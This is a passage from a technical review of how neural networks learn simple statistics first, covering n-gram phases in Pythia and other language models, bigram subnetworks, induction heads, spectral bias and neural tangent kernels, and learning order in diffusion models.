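A real model turns each token into an embedding, a learned list of numbers that can take any value. The second theorem is that two collections of text with the same n-gram statistics up to order k also have the same moments up to order k under any fixed table of embeddings. This holds because each embedding coordinate is a weighted sum of one-hot coordinates. A product of k such sums expands into a weighted sum of products of at most k one-hot coordinates, and the averages of those products are the n-gram statistics that already match.

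The order of a statistic is the number of tokens it involves, however far apart they are. How often "the" comes two places before "dog" is a second-order statistic, and so is how often a closing bracket comes 500 tokens after an opening one. The frequency of "as well as" is third-order, even though the three words are adjacent. The bias toward low-order statistics is therefore no basis for predicting whether a network learns nearby pairs before distant ones.

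The experiments on text match fewer second-order statistics than the experiments on images. A Gaussian clone of a photograph collection reproduces the covariance of every pair of pixels, however far apart they are. An equivalent clone of a text collection would have to reproduce the frequency of every skip-gram as well as every bigram. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has 100 million possible ordered pairs, and each distance between the two tokens requires a separate table of that size. Belrose and colleagues left out skip-grams because of the memory they would need, so their test texts reproduce only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs.

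### Testing Pythia on bigram text

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI that ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI released many checkpoints, or copies saved during training, for each model. The checkpoints are closely spaced early on, when n-gram learning happens.

The researchers counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, the text collection that Pythia trained on, and generated artificial text from the counts. In unigram text, each token is drawn independently according to its overall frequency. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. Both are maximum-entropy texts for the chosen frequencies, so they serve the same purpose as the Gaussian images. Each sample was 2,049 tokens long.

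The entropy of the unigram text is 2.89 bits per byte (about one character of English), and that of the bigram text is 2.04. Entropy is the lowest average loss possible, even for a predictor that uses the exact frequencies. The closer a model's loss on the bigram text is to 2.04, the more closely its predictions on that text match those of a bigram table.

Loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, and the unigram loss reached its low point first. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024. A full Pythia run has 143,000 steps, so this all happened in the first 1% of training. The rise resembles the later decline in image classifiers' accuracy on synthetic images.

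After step 1,024 the losses fell again, which did not happen in the image experiments. An image classifier processes each synthetic image separately, but a language model given 1,000 tokens of bigram text can infer from them what kind of text it is, an ability called in-context learning. If this explains the second fall, a model should predict the end of a sample better than the beginning. Belrose and colleagues tested this on six checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model. In the early checkpoints the loss was the same at every position. By step 1,000 it declined somewhat across unigram samples, and after step 8,000 it declined across bigram samples too. They describe this evidence as correlational. In smaller models the loss seemed to rise again late in training, perhaps because these models have less capacity to retain early n-gram features alongside later ones.

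The curves hardly changed between runs with different random seeds, and a much longer learning-rate warm-up had no consistent effect on their shape. The results for three- and four-token sequences were less clear. Loss on those texts never rose, although the three-token curve flattened at about the time the unigram and bigram curves were rising. The order is therefore clear for unigrams and bigrams, but the method gives little evidence about what comes after them. It also tests only one of Belrose and colleagues' two conditions for "using" a statistic, since it deletes higher-order information but never transfers low-order statistics from one kind of text to another.

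### N-gram phases on real sentences

A network's response to bigram text, which is nonsense, may not reveal much about how it handles ordinary sentences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used real sentences that did not occur in the models' training data. They recorded the models' log probabilities for tens of thousands of words in these sentences, then measured how well these correlated with n-gram log probabilities, for n from one to five.

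They did this for 1,418 checkpoints, including those from Pythia models of every size, two sizes of GPT-2 and 18 models they had trained themselves. The 18 were six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. A transformer can directly access any earlier token, whereas Mamba and RWKV process the text in order and carry a running summary forward.

In every family, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to sequences of five words. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. The three architectures that Michaelov and colleagues trained behaved very similarly, and from step 80 onwards the probabilities from any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or more. The order of the peaks evidently doesn't depend on anything peculiar to transformers, though the Mamba and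 RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

Correlations on natural text need careful interpretation, because any two good predictors of English will agree to some extent. The five-word probabilities also include shorter statistics, because when a five-word sequence never occurs in the training data, the calculation falls back on the last four words, then three, and so on. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a single regression that predicted a model's log-probabilities from the unigram probability, the five-word probability and the word's similarity in meaning to its context. The weight on the unigram probability rose first, while the weight on the five-word probability dipped slightly below zero. Then the unigram weight fell and the five-word weight rose.

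When unigrams mattered most, the three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. After that, they still explained at least half, even in the largest models. The unigram weight never disappeared, and late in training the models still gave common words higher probabilities than the five-word probabilities alone would suggest.

The phases could depend on the number of training steps or on the amount of data, and their timing is weak evidence against the amount of data. Pythia models read about 2 million tokens per step, and the other models read about half a million. If the number of tokens determined when each phase began, the other models would have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia, but they generally needed fewer. The evidence is weak because the two groups also differed in their training data. Within the Pythia family, larger models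 entered the phases earlier, but the smaller GPT-2 model entered them before the larger one.

What happens above 12 billion parameters is less certain, in part because developers seldom publish intermediate checkpoints, as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows the OLMo-2 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, on questions such as which of two countries is larger. In the study's controlled experiments, models went through a phase of answering according to how often each entity appears in text, which is something like using a unigram statistic. The experiments trace this phase to the fact that a few names are extremely common while most are rare. However, the earliest OLMo-2 checkpoint in the study is from step 1,000. Pythia models had already passed their low points on unigram and bigram text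 by that step, so the OLMo-2 checkpoints are probably too late to show the first n-gram phases in a larger model.

### Bigrams inside the trained network

When a model's predictions stop resembling bigram predictions, the network may have overwritten its knowledge of bigrams, or kept it and added to it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for that knowledge in the weights. They froze a model's weights and trained a mask that keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask to make the model output bigram probabilities while keeping as few weights as possible.

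In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, a mask that kept 0.17% of the weights, not counting embeddings, produced predictions that correlated with the bigram table at 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model. Across model sizes, keeping more than about 10 million weights did not improve results, so the bigram subnetwork takes up a smaller share of larger models. The first layer's feedforward block contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other part. This makes sense because the block processes each position separately, and a bigram prediction depends only on the current token.

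These subnetworks reproduced bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the complete model most resembled a bigram table. So the network was still improving its bigram knowledge when its outputs already reflected longer patterns. The knowledge then became slightly harder to extract, with the best correlation for 500,000 weights falling from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the network may have adapted some of these weights to more refined predictions.

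Removing the bigram subnetwork from a fully trained model raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger set of weights selected to imitate the whole model as well as possible. Removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, a model produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Models thus seem to keep using bigram knowledge long after it stops being visible in their predictions. Image classifiers that fail on Gaussian samples could likewise still be using low-order statistics.

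The search also finds bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, particularly when they use a trained model's embeddings, so some of the fit must come from the mask itself. But the correlations are lower in these models, and chance alone wouldn't explain why removing the subnetwork does so much damage.

Chang and Bergen also searched for small subnetworks that imitate the full model rather than a bigram table. When the penalty on size was strong enough, the subnetworks behaved more like the bigram table than like the full model. If a network can use only a few weights, bigram prediction is apparently close to the best use of them.

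### Interactions among many tokens

N-gram tables become impractical beyond a few tokens because most long sequences never recur. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using neural networks to generate the clone datasets. Their method also includes tokens that are far apart.

They measured order by the number of tokens in an interaction. A distribution over texts has only pairwise interactions if the logarithm of a text's probability is a sum of terms that each involve at most two tokens, at any distance from each other. A three-token interaction is a term that no sum of pairwise terms can reproduce. Interactions are not the same as cumulants, because a distribution with only pairwise interactions can have nonzero cumulants of every order. Among all distributions with the same pair frequencies,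 the one with maximum entropy has only pairwise interactions.

The generating networks fill in a missing token from the tokens around it. In a network with one layer, every surrounding token contributes separately to the score of each candidate, so the network can represent only pairs. Two layers with a squaring operation between them can represent triples, because squaring a sum produces products of two surrounding tokens, and the missing token is the third. Each further layer doubles the number of surrounding tokens in a product. With n layers, the highest possible order is

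2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1

which gives 3, 9 and 33 for networks of two, four and six layers.

Rende and colleagues trained these three networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They made the clones by starting from real stories and repeatedly hiding and redrawing one token at a time. The clone limited to order three has recognisable phrases but little grammar, as in "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

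They then trained an ordinary transformer on the real stories and tested it on the clones. It was a BERT model, which predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The loss was the same on all the clones until about step 6,000, although it was already falling fast by then. After that, the clones differed in how long the loss continued to improve:

| Highest interaction order in the clone | When the loss largely stopped improving |
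|---|---|
| 3 | About 10,000 steps |
| 9 | About 30,000 steps |
| 33 | Still improving at 100,000 steps |

A small GPT model, which predicts the next token, gave a similar result. Its loss on low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the others kept falling. The BERT result also held on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Even the simplest of these clones contains three-token interactions, so the experiment can't show a network moving from second-order to third-order statistics. It does show that the ordering continues far beyond that point, which the image experiments could not establish. The levelling off means that further training on real stories no longer helped with the simple clone, but the network may not have learned every three-token interaction by then. The clones may also retain traces of the real stories they started from. Rende and colleagues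 compared clones after 20 and 70 rounds of redrawing and found nearly the same losses, though they don't rule the problem out.

They also trained one of their own generating networks, with three layers, on artificial sequences whose tokens interacted only in groups of four. The loss plateaued at the level of the best pairwise approximation, then at that of the best three-token approximation, before reaching the four-token solution. The layers changed in order from last to first. On TinyStories, by contrast, the GPT model's loss fell smoothly. As with images, the stages are much sharper in synthetic data than in natural data.

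### Counting within the prompt

A network stores the frequencies of its training data in its weights, but it can also count tokens in its current context, as Pythia apparently does late in training. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, isolated this second ability by giving each training sequence its own random bigram probabilities. Bigram frequencies stored in the weights would not help the network predict a new sequence, because each sequence has different probabilities.

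Suppose a network has read the sequence A B A A B A and has to predict the next token. The unigram strategy counts how often each token has occurred. B makes up two of the six tokens, so its estimated probability is about 0.33. The bigram strategy looks only at what followed A, which was B twice and A once. When all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds one to each count:

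(2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6

A two-layer transformer first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then used the unigram strategy for a long time before moving quickly to the bigram strategy. When each token depended on the previous two, the transformer went through a fourth stage, in which it based its predictions on counts of what had followed the last two tokens.

The bigram strategy requires both layers. The first layer gives each position a copy of the token before it. The second finds positions whose preceding token is the same as the current token and counts the tokens there. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head. A one-layer transformer never got beyond the earlier stages.

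Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the unigram stage helps the network reach the bigram stage. They changed the training sequences so that unigram counts carried no information about the next token. Transformers trained on these sequences skipped the long plateau and learned the bigram strategy faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. So learning the unigram strategy had delayed the bigram strategy. Ricci and colleagues found the opposite kind of effect in textures, where low-order statistics that revealed nothing about the label helped networks learn phases faster. Whether low-order statistics help or delay learning higher-order ones seems to depend on the task.

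A simplified version of the transformer suggests why the unigram strategy comes first. It has one set of weights for how far back it attends and another for which tokens it matches. At the first training step, the gradient moves the matching weights in the right direction, but it moves the position weights mainly towards the current token, not the previous one. A network that attends to the current position and has barely begun to match tokens produces unigram counts. The gradient clearly pushes the position weights towards the previous token only at the second step, after the matching weights have changed.

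Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why a network can stay at such a stage for so long. For a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the gradient almost vanishes at weights that implement a shorter n-gram strategy than the data require. They call these weights near-stationary points. The proof uses the fact that the gradient with respect to any one weight is

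E[(p̂ − p) · s]

where p̂ is the list of predicted probabilities, p is the list of true ones and s describes how the logarithms of the predicted probabilities respond to a small change in that weight.

Suppose B follows A with probability 0.7 if the token before A was also A, and 0.3 if it was B, and that both cases are equally common. A network using the bigram strategy predicts 0.5 every time, so its error is −0.2 in the first case and +0.2 in the second. Because the network ignores the earlier token, a small change to its weights affects its output equally in both cases, and the two errors' contributions to the gradient cancel. To improve, the network would have to use the earlier token. But in the construction that Varre and colleagues analyse, the first layer doesn't retrieve that token and the second layer doesn't use it. Changing only one of the layers has no effect on the output,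 so neither receives a gradient.

The gradient is exactly zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention weights. The theorem explains why a network that reaches one of these points will stay near it for some time, but it doesn't show that training will reach them from the lowest order upwards. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

Varre and colleagues extend the argument, under some assumptions, to strategies that use non-adjacent tokens, such as predicting from only the token two places back. In their data, this token is on average as informative as the preceding one. Yet in their experiment, both attention heads (the parts of the first layer that fetch earlier tokens) first learned to attend to the preceding token, and one later switched to the token two places back. The theorem does not explain why the heads learned to use the preceding token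 first.

The names of the stages also suggest cleaner strategies than trained networks always use. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that an induction head can count partial matches as well as exact ones. In the version they construct, each earlier position in the passage gets a weight of

exp(sum of βᵢ over the context tokens that match)

where βᵢ is an adjustable number for the i-th token back. With two context tokens and both β values equal to 2, a full match counts e⁴ ≈ 55, a match on one token counts e² ≈ 7.4 and a position with no match counts 1. If every β is zero, all positions count equally and the result is a unigram count. If they are very large, only exact matches matter. A network could therefore move from low to high order by gradually increasing a few numbers.

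Partial matches are useful because exact repetitions of a long context are rare in a short passage. D'Angelo and colleagues found that, in settings where shorter contexts carry relevant evidence, trained transformers equalled or beat the classical counting methods they were compared with. Lower-order counts may therefore remain useful to a network that has learned to use higher-order ones.

In ordinary language training, models seem to learn the n-gram frequencies of their training data before they learn to count n-grams in the prompt. Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which the attention heads that do this counting form only after the model has learned the n-grams of its training data. Pythia's timing is consistent with this order, since its loss on bigram text first reached a low point by step 256, but in-context learning of bigrams appeared only after step 8,000.

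### Distance in hierarchical languages

The n-gram experiments don't separate order from distance, because a five-token sequence involves more tokens than a bigram and also reaches further back. Researchers can study distance using artificial languages with a tree structure. Each text begins with a hidden symbol at the top of the tree, which produces several symbols below it, and these produce others until the bottom row forms the text. Rende and colleagues describe work by Cagnetta and colleagues in which transformers learned correlations over longer distances as the training set grew, and so recovered higher levels of the tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found a similar progression over training time.

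A simple calculation suggests how the amount of data could produce this order. Suppose every symbol in a tree is +1 or −1 and produces two others, and its correlation with the symbol directly above it is 0.7. Two tokens with the same parent are two links apart, so their correlation is 0.7² = 0.49. The correlation is about 0.24 for tokens four links apart and about 0.12 for tokens six links apart. Distinguishing a correlation r from zero takes roughly 1/r² examples, so detecting these three correlations takes about 4, 17 and 72 examples, respectively.

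All three correlations are second-order statistics, yet detecting the weakest takes about 17 times as many examples as detecting the strongest. The relevant distance between tokens is their distance in the tree, not in the text. The second and third tokens are adjacent in the text, but they have different parents and so are at least four links apart in the tree. In this example, how soon a learner can detect a correlation depends on its strength, not its statistical order.

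The order of the statistics can matter again when a network needs to predict accurately. A single token gives only noisy information about the hidden symbol above it, so a network can better predict a token in another branch by combining several tokens from one branch. That prediction involves more tokens as well as longer distances. When a network trained on a hierarchical language, or on natural text with similar structure, starts to predict better with longer contexts, the improvement may therefore come from weak pairwise correlations, higher-order statistics or both.

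## The preference for low frequencies, and how it differs

Spectral bias is the tendency of a neural network to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying ones. It is easy to confuse with the distributional simplicity bias because in both cases the network learns something simple first, and the two often predict the same learning order for natural images.

The clearest case is a function of one number z between 0 and 1, built by adding sine waves:

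g(z) = A₁ sin(2πk₁z + φ₁) + A₂ sin(2πk₂z + φ₂) + …

The frequency kᵢ is the number of cycles wave i completes between z = 0 and z = 1, and Aᵢ and φᵢ are its amplitude and phase. Almost any function of z can be written as a sum of such waves, though it may need infinitely many. When a function has many inputs, each wave has a direction as well as a frequency.

### The founding experiments

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named this preference "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a six-layer network with 256 neurons per layer to fit a sum of ten waves with frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50, using 200 evenly spaced inputs and 80,000 training steps. Every 100 steps, they measured what fraction of each wave the network had reproduced. It fitted the low frequencies first, even when the higher frequencies had larger amplitudes, rising from 0.1 at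 frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the network's fit to the high frequencies most.

Another group found the same order independently and called it the frequency principle. Its first paper, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), limited the claim to functions dominated by low frequencies. In a follow-up called *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) fitted sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x) with a network of 8,000 hidden neurons. The network matched sin(x) quickly, sin(3x) much more slowly and sin(5x) last.

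Image classifiers are harder to test. A classifier of handwritten digits is a function of 784 pixel values, too many to compute all its frequencies. Xu and colleagues instead measured frequencies along one direction at a time, usually the direction in which the images vary most. They also averaged each image's label with the labels of similar images to get a low-frequency part of the target, and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error on the low-frequency part fell faster, including in VGG16, a large convolutional network. Rahaman and colleagues added waves to the MNIST labels as noise. Low-frequency noise hurt performance on clean labels, but high-frequency noise barely affected the best score, because the network learned the true labels before it fitted the noise. These image tests are coarser than the sine-wave experiments but agree with them.

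Not every method that improves an answer step by step fits low frequencies first. Xu and colleagues solved a differential equation with both a neural network and the Jacobi method, a standard numerical technique, and the Jacobi method removed the high-frequency errors first. The preference for low frequencies must therefore come from something about neural networks.

### Why very wide networks fit low frequencies first

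The usual explanation relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. For a network f with weights w₁, w₂, …, it is

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂wⱼ)

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors e(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ over the training examples. A small step of gradient descent then changes the output at x by

−η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) e(xᵢ)

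In a very wide network, each weight moves so little that K stays almost constant during training. The errors then follow a simple rule. Some patterns of error, called eigenfunctions, keep their shape when multiplied by the kernel and only change in size. The factor for eigenfunction k is its eigenvalue μₖ. If cₖ is the amount of eigenfunction k in the current error, each step multiplies cₖ by 1 − ημₖ, so after t small steps

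cₖ(t) = cₖ(0) exp(−ημₖt)

Suppose the error has two components, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the learning rate η is 0.01. The component with eigenvalue 1 falls to 1% of its initial size in about 460 steps. At that point, the other component is still at more than 95% of its initial size, and it takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1%.

High frequencies have small eigenvalues because a change to a weight usually moves the outputs for neighbouring inputs in the same direction. If the error is a slow wave, neighbouring inputs have errors of the same sign, so their contributions to the weight's update add up. If it is a fast wave, positive and negative errors lie close together, so their contributions largely cancel.

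For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are therefore sine and cosine waves, and one can calculate its eigenvalues exactly. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-layer network in which only the first layer trains. The eigenvalue for a wave of frequency k shrinks roughly as 1/k², so a wave of frequency 30 takes about 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 3. On a sphere in d dimensions, the learning time grows roughly as kᵈ. With d = 10, doubling a high frequency multiplies the time by about 1,000.

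The power depends on the network. For a solvable one-layer network, *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed to learn a frequency grows as its fourth power, so learning a frequency twice as high takes 16 times as many steps.

By 2026 few researchers doubted the effect, but the kernel explanation was still incomplete. *Spectral methods* (2026) calls it an analytical explanation "for certain situations". The main gap is that the kernel K is constant only in the limit of infinite width. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) contrasts this regime with one in which the network learns features and the kernel changes. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) adds that analyses of a fixed kernel give little guidance on how to redesign a network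 of ordinary width.

Xu and colleagues offer an argument that doesn't require infinite width. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the gradient from a lower frequency is larger than the gradient from a higher one for nearly all settings of the weights, provided the weights are small enough. That condition limits the argument, because weights grow during training.

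### What weakens or reverses the preference

**Input density.** Networks learn faster where they have more data. Basri and colleagues found that on a circle, the time to learn a wave of frequency k near a given point grows as k²/p, where p is the density of training inputs there. A wave of frequency 6 should therefore take 36/40, or 0.9, times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1 in a region with one-fortieth the density. In one experiment, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the low-frequency part of the target well in a sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense region. Within any one region, the network still learned low frequencies first. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias toward low frequencies persists with unevenly spaced inputs and proposes loss functions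 that adjust it.

**Fourier features.** Engineers who want a network to learn fine detail often replace the input z with a list of waves, such as sin(2πbz) and cos(2πbz) for several frequencies b. If one of those frequencies is 20, a target of frequency 20 is just a weighted sum of the new inputs, and even a linear model can learn it quickly. For such a model the kernel is

K(z, z′) = Σ_b cos(2πb(z − z′))

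When every frequency b is a whole number, the waves at those frequencies are the only eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues. If the inputs are evenly spread and the only frequency is b = 20, the linear model can learn a wave of frequency 20 but never one of frequency 1, which reverses the usual preference for low frequencies.

Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs along a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with up to 20 petals, and used targets with frequencies from 20 to 200. The preference for low frequencies weakened as the number of petals increased. A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a curve that turns back and forth, so the network could fit the target with lower frequencies across the plane. The frequency of a function depends on the coordinates, as the order of a statistic does.

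**Activation function.** The activation function is the nonlinear rule each neuron applies to its total input. Rahaman and colleagues used ReLU, which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and Xu and colleagues mostly used tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. Networks learned low frequencies first with both. ReLU has a sharp corner, so its content at frequency k falls off only as 1/k², whereas that of tanh falls off exponentially. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) therefore predicts a weaker bias with ReLU. But *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* cites work in which smoothed versions of ReLU reduced the bias, so smoothness alone doesn't determine how strong the bias is. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) finds that the bias returns in KANs, which learn their own activation functions,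 when successive inputs are correlated.

**Target amplitude.** A component's initial size doesn't affect the fraction of it that remains at a given time, because cₖ(0) multiplies the whole formula for cₖ(t). This fits the finding by Rahaman and colleagues that larger amplitudes at high frequencies did not change the order of learning, since they measured each wave as a fraction of its target. The result would look different if they had measured each wave's contribution to the loss, which initially falls at a rate proportional to μₖcₖ². In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, if the slow component starts 20 times as large as the fast one, it initially reduces the loss four times as fast (0.01 × 400 = 4), even though the network finishes learning it much later.

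### One bias concerns the function, the other the data

Spectral bias describes the function a network computes, in terms of which waves it has reproduced when the target is written as a sum of waves. The distributional simplicity bias instead concerns which statistics of the data affect the network's answers.

Frequency also depends on the scale of the inputs, unlike the order of a statistic. If we multiply every input by 10, a wave with 20 cycles per unit becomes one with 2, but the lowest order at which two classes differ stays the same.

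The two measures can disagree even in very simple tasks. Suppose z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a point belongs to class A when a given wave is positive and to class B when it is negative:

| Wave | Frequency | Mean of A, B | Variance of A, B | Lowest order at which the classes differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πz) | 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.021, 0.021 | One |
| cos(2πz) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.146, 0.021 | Two |
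| sin(20πz) | 10 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.083, 0.083 | One |

Shifting the slow wave, sin(2πz), by a quarter of a cycle raises its order from one to two at the same frequency, whereas sin(20πz) has ten times the frequency and is still of order one.

If a network has to fit the sum cos(2πz) + sin(20πz), spectral bias predicts that it will fit the cosine first. Ranking the two waves by statistical order would put the sine first, because z has zero covariance with the cosine and a covariance of −1/(20π), or about −0.016, with the sine. That covariance reflects only a slight downward trend, which accounts for about 0.6% of the sine's variance. A network could learn this trend early and still need a very long time to learn the ten cycles. So a network that uses a low-order statistic early has not necessarily learned the function that produced it.

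The perceptron of Refinetti and colleagues, whose boundary stayed straight throughout, is an example from actual training.

### Where they coincide: Boolean functions

The two measures match exactly for some functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of different coordinates, called its Fourier–Walsh expansion. The number of coordinates in a product is its degree, which corresponds to frequency. A product of degree one changes sign only when one particular coordinate flips, while a product of all the coordinates changes sign when any single coordinate flips.

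The majority vote of three coordinates, for example, is

y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

It has three terms of degree one and one of degree three. When all inputs are equally likely, the weight of a product P is the average E[yP]. If the two classes are also equally common, this is

E[yP] = ½(E[P | y = +1] − E[P | y = −1])

The right-hand side is half the difference between the two classes' values of the same moment, so a term of degree k in the function corresponds to a difference of order k between the classes. For the majority vote, the average of x₁ is ½ in one class and −½ in the other, which gives the weight of ½. The parity of three coordinates has only the term x₁x₂x₃, so its classes first differ at order three.

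Higher degree also corresponds to higher ordinary frequency. Xu and colleagues calculated that the parity of d coordinates is concentrated at frequencies of ±¼ in every direction at once and vanishes near zero frequency. The same calculation for a product of m coordinates gives peaks at ±¼ in each of m directions, a distance of √m/4 from zero. That distance is 0.25 for a single coordinate and 0.75 for a product of nine. Spectral bias and the distributional simplicity bias both predict that networks will struggle with parity.

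The match depends on the inputs being equally likely. Suppose each coordinate is independent but equals +1 three times as often as −1, so that its average is 0.5, and the label is x₁x₂. The label still has degree two, but E[yx₁] is now 0.5 and the mean of x₁ differs between the classes, so a learner can partly predict the label using means.

Researchers also use degree to describe which distributions a network can learn without labels. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) treat functions of only a few bits as the ones gradient-based training can readily use. They trained networks to reproduce collections of bit strings and found that the networks could fail to learn the parity of the whole string.

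### Low frequencies in natural images

The frequencies in Xu and colleagues' principle describe how quickly a network's output changes as its inputs change. Xu and colleagues stress that these differ from an image's spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. For example, a function that adds up the pixels of an image with alternating plus and minus signs detects the finest possible texture, which is a high spatial frequency. But the function is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate as any pixel gets brighter.

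Spatial frequencies matter for the distributional simplicity bias because they describe the covariance of images. Ricci and colleagues note that in natural images, the amplitude of a wave falls roughly as one over its spatial frequency. Its variance, the average squared amplitude, therefore falls roughly as one over the frequency squared. When image statistics are the same at every position, these waves are also the principal components, the uncorrelated directions into which the covariance matrix divides the data.

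This gives networks a reason to learn coarse structure first, and the reason involves no statistics above order two. A linear model that outputs w·x has the kernel x·x′. The kernel's eigenvalue along a principal component is the variance of the inputs in that direction, apart from a factor for the number of examples. By the exponential formula, a component with a hundredth of another's variance takes 100 times as long to learn. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) describes earlier work that found the same dependence on the input covariance in deep linear networks and called it principal component bias.

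The features a network learns first are not always the ones its task requires. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) identifies reliance on low spatial frequencies as a shortcut in tasks that depend on texture.

High variance can also help a network learn higher-order statistics. Ricci and colleagues trained a single neuron to detect a change in the phase of one wave, which appears only in fourth-order statistics. With equal variance at all frequencies, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as the cube of the input dimension. They conjecture that the growth is nearly linear when the wave has large variance, as low spatial frequencies do in photographs. How fast a network learns a statistic depends on both its order and the variance of the directions involved.

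### Order within the covariance in diffusion models

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, worked out how these differences in variance affect diffusion models. They first analysed a linear denoiser, which sees an image with added noise of variance σ² and tries to recover the original. If vₖ is the variance of the clean images along principal component k, the error in the corresponding weights shrinks as

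exp(−2η(σ² + vₖ)t)

Components with high variance converge first. When the noise is much larger than the variances of two components, they converge at nearly the same speed. But generating an image requires denoising at many noise levels, including very low ones where the speeds differ greatly. Wang and Pehlevan calculated that the time until the generated images have the right variance along a component is roughly proportional to 1/vₖ. They suggest this may explain why diffusion models often get fine details such as finger joints wrong if training stops too early.

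They then trained nonlinear networks and fitted the learning time to v^(−α). An α of 1 matches the linear theory, and an α of 0 means variance has no effect on learning time. Some components start with too little variance and have to gain it, while others start with too much, so the two groups can have different exponents.

| Network | Training data | α |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gaussian, 256 dimensions | 1.08 |
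| Fully connected | Gaussian, 512 dimensions | 1.05 (gaining), 1.13 (losing) |
| Fully connected | Face photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.48 (gaining), 0.35 (losing) |
| Convolutional U-Net | The same photographs | About 0 |

The theory is very accurate for Gaussian data, even though the network is nonlinear. On photographs, the network still learns higher-variance components first, but the gaps between learning times are smaller. With an exponent of 0.48, a component with a hundredth of the variance takes about 9 times as long to learn, rather than 100 times. These fits exclude components whose initial variance was between half and twice the target, because their learning times were unreliable.

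The convolutional U-Net, the usual network for image diffusion, hardly followed the order of variance. Early in training it produced small coherent patches instead of the blurred outline of a face, and all the components that had to gain variance did so at about the same time. Wang and Pehlevan think the likely cause is that convolutional filters cover only a few neighbouring pixels, so changing one filter affects many spatial frequencies together. Convolutional networks with 4 channels (filters applied in parallel) learned more slowly and in a clearer order of variance than those with 128 channels, which learned the components almost simultaneously.

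Yet the convolutional U-Net that Bardone and colleagues trained did use low-order statistics first. The two studies used different images and measurements, so they are not exactly comparable, but together they suggest that a network can learn low-order statistics first without learning low spatial frequencies first. An explanation of the distributional simplicity bias must therefore account for more than the tendency to learn high-variance directions quickly.

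## Why low-order statistics give a larger early training signal

In the gradient-size account, a network learns low-order statistics first because they contribute more to the gradient than higher-order ones at the start of training, when its weights have no particular relation to the structure of its data. Gradient descent makes the fastest progress where the gradient is largest.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that higher-order statistics contribute less to the early training signal. Researchers have supported this claim with a calculation for a single neuron, a looser argument about the loss of any network, and theorems about how long a neuron takes to find a hidden direction in its data.

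### A single neuron

Refinetti and colleagues did the calculation for the perceptron, whose output is σ(s), where s = w·x/√d is the weighted sum of its inputs. The labels are y = +1 and y = −1, both equally common, and the loss is (σ(s) − y)². On average, a training step changes the weight wᵢ by an amount proportional to

E[(y − σ(s)) σ′(s) xᵢ]

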